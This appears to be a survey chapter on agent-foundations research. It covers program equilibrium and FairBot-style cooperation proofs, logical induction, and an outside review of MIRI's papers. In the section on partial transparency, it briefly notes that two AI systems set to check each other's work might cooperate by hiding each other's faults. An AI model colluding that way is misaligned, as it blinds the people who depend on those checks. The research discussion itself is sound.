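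When the rules are the obstacle, the remedy is a commitment device, such as a contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. A seller who cuts prices then wins no customers from the others, because their prices fall too, so all of them can charge the monopoly price.

To an economist, most of the dilemmas behind UDT look like games that lack a commitment device. Parfit's hitchhiker would sign a contract to pay $1,000 in town or forfeit $2,000. Even a CDT agent would then pay, because refusing costs more, and the driver would know this and offer the ride. This explains why the hitchhiker dies without a contract and how a contract would help, but it doesn't settle whether it is rational to pay without one once safely in town. An economist also couldn't learn much by watching someone pay, because that person may be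 following UDT, acting honestly or protecting their reputation.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to fit into this picture. The agent forgets nothing, yet the best plan before the toss is to pay, and after tails it looks better to refuse. This is not a counterexample to the theorem about good memories, which assumes that an agent's payoff depends only on what has actually happened. Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. One could restore the assumption by adding the prediction to the model as an event. Suppose that after heads Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent, which cannot tell that it is a copy. An agent asked to pay then has an even chance of being the copy. If it cares about what the original receives, paying is still worth $4,950 on average, as it was before the toss.

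The underlying disagreement is about where commitment comes from. Under UDT, an agent should act as though it had made a binding agreement, even if nobody offered it one. Economists usually assume that a player will keep a burdensome promise only if something in the game or the player's preferences provides a reason to. This assumption is sensible for people, who often fail to bind themselves merely by deciding to, but it is less natural for a program, whose code already determines what it will do and may be open for others to read.

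### Programs as players

Economists had considered such players long before MIRI did. In 1984 Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. J. V. Howard published the same solution in 1988. In between, Binmore imagined players who exchange full descriptions of themselves as Turing machines before a game, though he thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Canning (1992) studied two players whose algorithms are common knowledge in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, published in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal. He found that they can play rationally if one limits the kinds of game and assumes that the opponents' algorithms are rational too.

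Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept of program equilibrium. Tennenholtz (2004) gave the concept its name in *Program Equilibrium*, where he rediscovered the copy-checking program and proved a much more general result. In his construction, every player submits the same program text, which has each player carry out an assigned part if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce. Any set of payoffs that the players can produce is therefore stable, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure with everyone else against them.

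Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player can therefore guarantee at least 1 by defecting. In one equilibrium, both players cooperate. In another, the first always cooperates and the second cooperates three times in four, which gives them 1.5 and 2.25 on average. The first player would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Economists call such results folk theorems and had long known them for repeated games, where players can retaliate later. Tennenholtz proved one for a game that is played only once.

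Other economists replaced the programs with contracts. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters trace the literature from Tennenholtz to work on two-player contracts in 2010 and on players with private information in 2013. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012), also published in *Econometrica*, analyses contracts that depend on the Gödel codes of other contracts (numbers that encode their texts). *Contractible contracts in common agency problems* (Szentes, 2015) applies the idea where several parties contract with the same agent. It appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*, another leading journal.

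### A proof of cooperation

MIRI's main contribution to the subject began at a workshop it held in April 2013. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues knew most of this history, and their paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) credits McAfee, Howard, Binmore, Canning, and Peters and Szentes. It argues that cooperation between copies is brittle and that the obvious repairs fall short. A program with a list of approved opponents can cooperate only with those on the list. Running the opponent's code to see what it does fails if the opponent does the same, because neither simulation ever finishes. Economists had noticed the brittleness too. Nakayama, of the economics department at Keio University, generalised Howard's program into one that also recognises similar programs as its kin.

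Barasz and colleagues built on a proof from an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Their program, FairBot, works like the one that Critch, Dennis and Russell later studied, but searches for proofs of any length from the axioms of arithmetic.

Suppose two people write FairBots separately. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The symbol □ means "there is a proof that". The argument that they cooperate is short:

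1. The first program's code guarantees that □B implies A, and the second program's code guarantees that □A implies B.
2. It follows that □A and □B together imply A and B.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove step 4 can prove "A and B" itself.

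Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The last step depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Here P stands for "A and B". A method due to Gödel gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is also provable. The claim that S is provable is provable too, because the system can check a proof of S. Together these give a proof of P, and by step 4, P is true if it is provable. So if S is provable, then P. This statement is equivalent to S, so the reasoning that established it is a proof of S. Since S is provable, P follows.

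A real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for searches limited to k characters, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. The proof the programs need must mention k, but writing k takes only as many characters as it has digits. The search limit therefore grows much faster than the proof, and the proof fits once k is large enough. Under this theorem, two different programs also cooperate if each searches far enough and cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

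FairBot cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, though it could safely defect and get a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. In addition to FairBot's condition, PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, while FairBot passes. PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for the test because FairBot defects against such a program only if it finds no proof that the program cooperates. Any such proof would be false, but arithmetic cannot rule one out because it cannot prove its own consistency.

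No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program one can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues pointed out that this is similar to what Canning and another economist, Luca Anderlini, had found about players who know each other's code.

### What economists could take from it

Economists usually judge results about such games by which payoffs an equilibrium can sustain, and the FairBot theorem added little by that measure because Tennenholtz's theorem already included mutual cooperation. Proof-based programs are a real advance in robustness, since programmers who have never consulted one another are more likely to reach cooperation with them than through an equilibrium that requires everyone to submit identical text. But the result assumes perfectly readable players and very long proofs. Barasz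 and colleagues did not think that the results applied straightforwardly even to governments or corporations, and presented them as showing what is possible rather than what is practical.

Economists could also accept the theorem without changing their view of rational choice, although Critch argued that it challenges causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. What the second prints cannot affect the first, so a causal reasoner would conclude that the second gains by printing "defect". Critch replied that this gain is illusory, because it is logically impossible for FairBot to cooperate with an opponent that defects against it.

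A game theorist can agree about the programs and still deny that there is a problem for CDT. On this view, the programmer makes the decision earlier, by choosing which program to submit, and that choice affects the opponent, which reads the program. The game of choosing programs involves no predictor and no counterpossible. This answer is convincing when someone writes a program for a game they know in advance. It is less useful for an agent that has to work out for itself what to do in a situation its designers did not foresee, which is the kind of agent MIRI wanted to understand.

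It is therefore only partly fair to say that economists ignored the subject. They had arrived at the idea of copy-based cooperation almost thirty years before the MIRI workshop, and had recommended keeping to the original plan in the driver's case before UDT existed. But they had not turned that recommendation into a general theory of rational choice, and their own framework gave them little reason to want one.

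### Simulation and partial transparency

Oesterheld (2018) later found a way to make simulation work. *Robust program equilibrium* proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. If that probability is 1 per cent, a chain of two such programs simulating each other ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start. Oesterheld's program cooperates only 1 per cent of the time against a program that always defects. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The paper came out in *Theory and Decision*, where Howard had published thirty years earlier.

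Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer continued this work at Carnegie Mellon University in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Unlike programs that check whether the opponent's code matches their own, the programs they study respond identically to any two opponents that behave identically. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces exact analysis of the opponent's code with a language model's approximate reading of it.

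The proofs have also become more secure. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to formalise games between programs with limited searches. It also settles an open problem about what happens when a program that requires a proof of cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

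Duclaux and colleagues then dropped the assumption that players can read each other perfectly. In their model, a designer decides how much each program learns about its opponent, an approach they took from economists' work on information design. Greater transparency led to more cooperation in their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. They do not think this is always good, because two AI systems meant to check each other's work may cooperate by hiding each other's faults.

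## What is logical uncertainty, and what was proved about it?

FairBot defects whenever it fails to prove that its opponent will cooperate, even when cooperation is likely. *Math for AI safety* (2026), in an invitation to mathematicians, raises the possibility of a more flexible program that estimates the probability of cooperation. But the opponent's code already determines what the opponent will do, so the estimate would express logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory cannot represent. In 2016 MIRI researchers proved that an algorithm can manage logical uncertainty well in a precise sense, though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

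### A distant digit of π

Suppose someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π has to say how likely it is to be a 7. They have no apparent reason to favour any of the ten digits, so 1/10 seems right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why standard probability theory forbids this answer. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, meaning that the first cannot be true while the second is false. So the person must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the claim that it is contradicts arithmetic and must have probability 0. The theory permits only these two answers and does not help anyone find out which is correct.

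Ten cents is still the sensible price for a ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit is a 7. Someone who trades tickets on many distant digits, but can't compute any of them, can expect about one in ten to pay. Buying at 20 cents would lose 10 cents a ticket on average, and selling at 5 cents would lose 5 cents.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used bets to defend the laws of probability. Someone whose prices break those laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But the 10-cent price is also irrational by that test. A bookmaker who has computed the digit is certain to profit by buying tickets at 10 cents if it is a 7 and selling them if it is not. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that only a logically omniscient person would be safe from every such bookmaker.

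### What each field wanted from a solution

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. The Philosophy of Science Association (1967) published a panel discussion of personal probability in its journal that December, with papers by Savage, Ian Hacking and Abner Shimony. Hacking's paper, *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking, 2012), begins with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that took the cost of thinking into account. Hacking suggested relaxing the rule about implication until the person has proved that A implies B. That allows the person to assign a probability of 1/10 to a particular digit, but it doesn't explain why 1/10 is a better answer than 9/10.

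In 1980, Clark Glymour gave philosophers of science another reason to care about logical uncertainty. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's general relativity explained the shift, physicists counted it as strong evidence for the theory. But according to Bayes' theorem, evidence E changes the probability of a theory H from P(H) to P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). If E is already certain, P(E | H) and P(E) are both 1, so the probability of H stays the same.

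In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber answered that what scientists newly discovered was that H implies E. This discovery can raise the probability of H only if they were previously unsure of the implication, and so not logically omniscient. Philosophers still disagree about whether the answer works. Two proposals from 2015 extended it to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* calls these extensions unsound or under-motivated, and Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of this type can succeed. These philosophers want to explain how evidence supports a theory, which does not require a method for calculating the probability of a digit.

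Haim Gaifman came closer to such a method in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He let an agent assign probabilities to a limited set of arithmetical sentences, and required the probabilities to be consistent only as far as the agent's limited deductions could show.

Economists wanted a representation theorem. In Savage's framework, two logically equivalent descriptions of an act must be equally good, but a person who has not noticed the equivalence may prefer one of them. Barton Lipman showed in 1999, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, how to represent such a person as maximising expected utility. His representation includes states that are logically impossible but that the person has not ruled out, such as a state in which the digit of π has the wrong value. The theorem can represent somebody who pays 10 cents for the ticket just as well as somebody who pays 90.

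Computer scientists encountered the problem when they studied knowledge. In the usual model, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits its information. Mathematical theorems are true in all of them, so the agent knows every theorem. In the 1980s Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern designed logics without this consequence. In one of them, an agent explicitly believes a statement only if it is also aware of it. In another, an agent has several clusters of beliefs that may contradict one another. These logics are useful for describing what a machine with limited reasoning power believes, but they cannot express a degree of belief such as 1/10, because an agent either believes a statement or does not.

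A solution in one of these fields might not have satisfied researchers in the others, and they seldom used one another's work. Even Garrabrant and colleagues, who surveyed the earlier literature widely, mention Lipman only for a 1991 paper, in a list of work they say they neglected.

Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, wrote in 2026 that discussions of logical omniscience often ignore the central problem of how agents store and retrieve information. A chess player may know every move the opponent could make and still not see the checkmate until somebody points it out. If Schwarz is right, an account of limited reasoners must explain how they reach their beliefs as well as describe which beliefs they end up with.

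### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their method to have two of them: a computer could carry it out, and nobody could run a Dutch book against it in practice. Ten of the others turned out to follow from these two.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a public list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every statement with a proof of at most n characters.

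A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell. Its running time on day n may be at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders may depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never makes the orders jump.

To judge a trader, one values its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the proved statements have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and the prover first lists the statement on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has put $49.50 at risk by day 99. From day 100, every share is certain to be worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit can keep growing forever, so it exploits the market.

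The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is called a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than de Finetti's test, in which the bookmaker might know any logical fact. These traders have limited time and cannot compute a sufficiently remote digit of π before they have to trade.

Traders do not need to know what the sentences mean. Suppose the prover has listed "A or B", but neither A nor B can be proved on its own. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader could repeat this purchase every day, so a market that satisfies the criterion cannot keep those prices.

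### How the algorithm sets prices

It is not obvious that any prices can satisfy the criterion, because the prices must take account of orders that depend on the prices. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". It is true if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. But if a trader's orders change continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

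The algorithm uses this fact in four steps:

1. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than that.
2. It combines the traders into one. There is a list of all polynomial-time traders, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n of them. It includes trader number k once for every whole-dollar budget b, and multiplies its orders by 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink so fast that the whole collection can never lose more than $2.
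3. It looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Imagine raising each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, but never going above $1 or below $0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.
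4. Since those prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down exactly, it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices that are close enough. "Close enough" means that the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which adds up to no more than $1 over all the days.

If any trader could make unlimited profits against these prices, the combined trader could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and can lose at most $2 on everything else. But the combined trader can never gain more than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

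### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the other properties by describing a trader that would get rich if the prices lacked them. For example, the price of every sentence eventually settles, because if one kept moving between below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. They use similar arguments to show that the prices obey all the laws of probability in the limit. The prices of theorems approach $1, those of statements that the prover can refute approach $0, and those of sentences that it can neither prove nor refute settle in between.

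A logical inductor can predict theorems before they are proved, which is more impressive than getting them right by waiting for the proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far more than n days to run on input n, and no general proof covers every input. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down for each n. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a price near $1 by day n, long before anyone could check it by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

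The theory also gives the expected answer about π. If a series of digits is too remote for the traders to compute in time, and no trader can efficiently predict which of them are 7s, a logical inductor learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. If it kept pricing such sentences at 7 cents, a trader could buy them, wait for the prover to settle each one, and gain about 3 cents a share on average. The theorem requires the digits to be unpredictable, which is plausible for π, but it does not prove that they are. The theorem does explain why 1/10 is a better answer than 9/10, which neither Hacking's relaxed rule nor Lipman's theorem did.

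A logical inductor can also have sensible beliefs about itself. Given a series of sentences that each read "my price on day n is below 80 cents", it learns to set prices so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side they will fall on. It also learns to trust its future prices in most cases, so if it expects to give a statement a high probability after more computation, it gives the statement a high probability now.

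### Only in the long run

These guarantees imply very little about the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the prices on the first billion days with random numbers, and the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time.

There is also no general way to calculate how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin of error, a deadline after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. It could then decide whether a given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines. If the sentence is unprovable, its price settles below $1, so the price would eventually be outside some margin after the deadline for that margin. No program can decide provability for every sentence, so no program can compute such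 deadlines.

The algorithm is too slow to be practical, because it simulates more and more traders and finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction rather than to practical software. Solomonoff's theory resembles methods that statisticians use, but no computer can carry it out, whereas a computer could in principle run logical induction.

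Some of the missing properties matter for the rest of agent foundations. A logical inductor cannot direct its computation toward the question an agent needs to answer. The theory also does not supply the counterpossible reasoning that FDT requires. A logical inductor can give a conditional probability, such as the probability that the opaque box is empty given that the agent's program outputs "two boxes". But once the prover has refuted the claim about the output, the probability of that claim goes to zero, and the theory no longer guarantees a sensible conditional probability.

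Gaifman wanted a reasoner to approach certainty that a general law holds as it checks more and more instances of the law. The method lacks this property too, because no computable method can have it and also be consistent in the limit.

### Publication and later use

Logical induction combined abilities that two earlier MIRI papers had achieved separately. Neither paper had impressed the academics whom Open Philanthropy asked to review them, but the new result did much better, and a larger grant followed. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared at TARK, the conference where philosophers, economists and computer scientists meet. It presents the criterion as an answer to a problem that these fields already recognised, and credits Good, Savage, Hacking, Garber, Eells, and Fagin and Halpern. For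 lack of space, it leaves the proofs to the original paper, which is more than a hundred pages long. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and Schwarz later made a similar complaint about other theories.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, written nine years later, the philosophers Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study whether a computer could assign probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic. They cite Hacking, Garber and a 2021 paper by Richard Pettigrew on logical learning, but not logical induction, and conclude that they are "still unsure how to define a computable probability function" that learns logically. One paper is weak evidence of general neglect, but this one is about exactly the question that MIRI had tried to answer.

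Mercier and colleagues prove that no computable function can give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and also obey the usual rule for adding probabilities. If such a function existed, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in turn and accept each sentence or its negation, whichever kept the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The program would then answer every question in arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. A logical inductor is compatible with this result because its prices violate some laws of probability on any given day and satisfy all of them only in the limit.

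But they would probably not have accepted logical induction as a solution. They construct probabilities that a computer can approach in the limit, then reject them because nobody can tell how close the computer has come at any stage. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they usually know how quickly the error shrinks. The same objection applies to logical induction, which may take an unknown number of days to start assigning good probabilities to the nth sentence by day n. As a possible solution, Mercier and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds", much as Lipman had done in 1999.

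Logical induction has had more influence among people who already knew MIRI's work. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended its approach from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which they presented at TARK in 2023. Their agent faces a long series of choices, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. It keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follows those that yield the rewards they predict. This is close to ordinary learning theory, in which a learner tries to do as well as the best of many experts. *Math for AI safety* applies logical induction to programs like FairBot by putting a price on the sentence "the opponent will cooperate" and adjusting it as the proof search continues. The price gives a program a well-defined degree of confidence, but a program that plays only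 one game may have to act long before the guarantees take effect.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, builds on a common way of estimating quantities in mathematics, which is to treat things as independent until there is a reason not to. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 430. But if n is prime then n + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, so a better estimate is one in 215. Further arguments would change the estimate again. The paper asked whether a general method could turn arguments like these into an estimate without being misled by spurious ones. A logical inductor learns from long experience which patterns hold, whereas this method would have to give a reasonable answer to a single question from the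 arguments supplied. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties the method should have, found no existing candidate with all of them, and left open whether one exists.

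## What did computer scientists say when asked to review the work?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's recent results in agent foundations. It was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found the research hard to assess, because the work often belonged to no particular academic subfield and few people clearly had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers also reviewed the results.

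### How the review worked

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because the foundation wanted to know what an additional researcher would probably achieve. The foundation also wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who advised the foundation along with Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

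Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about "reflective reasoning", meaning how a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own. None was about decision theory or programs that read each other's code, and the outside reviewers included no philosophers or economists. The review therefore covered only the part of agent foundations closest to computer science.

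Two advisers read each of the four results that existed as papers. Three of those papers also had two outside reviewers each, and the fourth had one, because hardly anyone had the right background for it. That makes seven outside reviews, although Open Philanthropy counts eight outside reviewers. Logical induction had no outside review. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy.

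Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains all five outside reviews of the three finished papers and four of the advisers' reviews. The foundation did not publish the reviews of the remaining paper, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and described them only as very mixed.

The outside reviewers had to say what each paper added to existing knowledge, whether its arguments held up and whether it drew on the right literature. They also estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. The suggested answers ranged from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for one of a few people in the field. The reviewers judged a paper's importance for understanding good reasoning under limited computation, so they did not have to share MIRI's worries about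 AI. The advisers were responsible for judging whether the work would make AI safer.

### A theorem prover that can trust a weaker one

Suppose an operating system may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version of itself, it checks a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will check proofs about its own successors, so the old one needs some assurance that whatever the new version proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true.

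A formal system can, however, prove that whatever a slightly weaker system proves is true. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements this in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs. The method assumes that large cardinals exist, which are infinite sets so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. Any statement that can be proved by assuming n of these sets is true if n + 1 of them exist. A system that assumes ten can therefore justify trusting a successor that assumes nine, which can justify trusting one that assumes eight. According to MIRI, Kumar and others had already done part of the groundwork by defining within HOL what it means for HOL to prove something.

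The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such towers of reasoning to any depth in a general-purpose logic, and called the paper "exceptionally well-written". The reviewer estimated that roughly 20 people in the world had the background to begin a project like this immediately, since it requires both advanced logic and skilled programming. Universities could train a few more each year, but mostly focused on more fashionable topics.

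The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. They also did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. Kumar was leading a follow-up project, but progress was slow because HOL needed more development.

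Both advisers whose reviews were published thought well of the paper but doubted that it mattered much for AI safety. They expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, not by proving theorems. One added that a designer could simply allow for some large, finite number of successors. Soares replied that this would treat only a symptom. He did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers either, but he thought if an ideal method of reasoning about oneself fails, rough approximations to it probably will too.

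This was the most conventional of the papers. It had appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, Kumar worked at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, and Soares recalled that it left out the AI motivation entirely. An established research community could therefore recognise both the problem and the skill needed to solve it. One favourable review is weak evidence, but it shows that MIRI's work could impress a computer scientist who had never discussed it with the people there.

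### "Inductive Coherence"

*Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, was one of two papers that led to logical induction. A coherent assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences obeys all the laws of probability, and no computer can produce one for arithmetic. In 2012 Demski had suggested settling for an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities and approaches a coherent assignment in the limit. But such an algorithm might not give a sensible probability for the result of a long computation until it had run the computation, when the probability is no longer needed.

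Inductive coherence adds conditions meant to prevent this. One applies to any infinite series of sentences in which each implies the next. Coherent probabilities never fall along such a series and cannot exceed 1, so they approach a limit. The algorithm's provisional probabilities must also approach a limit, even though the algorithm is only at its nth stage when it assigns a probability to the nth sentence. The paper's main result is that an algorithm can meet all the conditions.

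The first outside reviewer was working on decision-making with limited computing power, and so was close to an ideal reader. The reviewer thought the paper was clear and its theorems apparently correct, but did not find the results "particularly interesting". In the reviewer's view, the paper did not explain why its conditions were the right ones, or why anyone should care about series in which each sentence implies the next. The reviewer also saw no obvious way to include what a person already believes, and was unsure what the final probability would mean for a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute.

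The algorithm is also extremely slow. Its running time grows roughly like 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion at n = 5 and has 309 digits at n = 10. Anyone who had to act sooner would need to know how close the current probability was to its final value, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could compute this in general. A similar limit turned out to apply to logical induction.

After glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, the same reviewer wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The problems in those papers had not excited the reviewer either. But the reviewer said to take this reaction with "a huge grain of salt" and expressed enthusiasm for the general area.

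Soares largely accepted the description. He said MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the usual methods of computer science, hoping that some important problems were neglected without being especially hard. On speed, he wrote that "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress because existing theories of ideal prediction, such as Solomonoff's, cannot be computed at all.

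The second outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought the work's importance was largely subjective. This reviewer wanted to see a natural example in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares conceded that the paper should have included one, and offered the axioms of arithmetic. There are infinitely many, so if a method treats them as independent and gives each a probability of, say, 1/2, the probability that they are all true is zero. The method then cannot reason on the assumption that they are all true.

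An adviser found the paper better written than most conference submissions, but was not persuaded that guarantees about the distant future would help with a system that thinks for a while and then acts. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common method for training programs by reward. Researchers found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how well things will go, then developed a version that corrects this. Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI's help.

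### The online-learning paper

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor asked how a forecaster could learn to predict slow computations from the results of quicker ones. They treated this as online learning, in which a forecaster makes a series of predictions and tries to do nearly as well as the best of a set of experts. The results of slow computations arrive late, and the delays can grow without limit. One reviewer pointed out that if the nth result arrives after e^n steps, only 13 results have arrived after a million steps, which is too few to tell which expert to follow.

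The paper therefore sets an easier goal by assuming that one of the experts already makes the best predictions possible, given what anyone could have observed so far. It presents an algorithm whose predictions approach that expert's. The algorithm compares experts on sparse selections of their predictions rather than their complete records. The paper describes its bounds on how long the algorithm takes to converge as "very weak".

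The first outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends. One step took a formula that limits the chance of a total exceeding a fixed number and applied it to a random number, for which the formula does not hold. For example, if the number is chosen after seeing the total, it can always be set below the total. The reviewer also thought that the proof did not account for all the information in certain variables, and that it assumed without argument that these variables form a Markov chain (a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before). The reviewer concluded that the results could not be considered established, but suspected that considerable effort would repair the proof.

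Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor published clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper. They confirmed which observations the variables depend on and that the variables form a Markov chain. Soares did not mention the random target in his reply, though the reviewer had suggested a fix for it.

The second reviewer also found the arguments not rigorous enough and pointed out an ambiguous definition. This reviewer thought any competent graduate student with enough mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two", because the paper shows only that an algorithm eventually finishes and ignores how long it takes. The first reviewer estimated that a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct argument. The longer estimate is easier to believe, because three people who knew the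 problem well had published a proof with gaps. Soares said he agreed with nearly everything in the second review, and did not defend the paper as difficult.

The reviewers disagreed about how much relevant research already existed. The second thought the problem was so new that there was little to build on. The first listed nine relevant works, including one from 2013 whose theorem covers delays that grow without limit, despite the paper's claim that it does not. The first reviewer also asked why the paper did not use the simplest standard method, which averages the experts' predictions and gives more weight to experts with better records.

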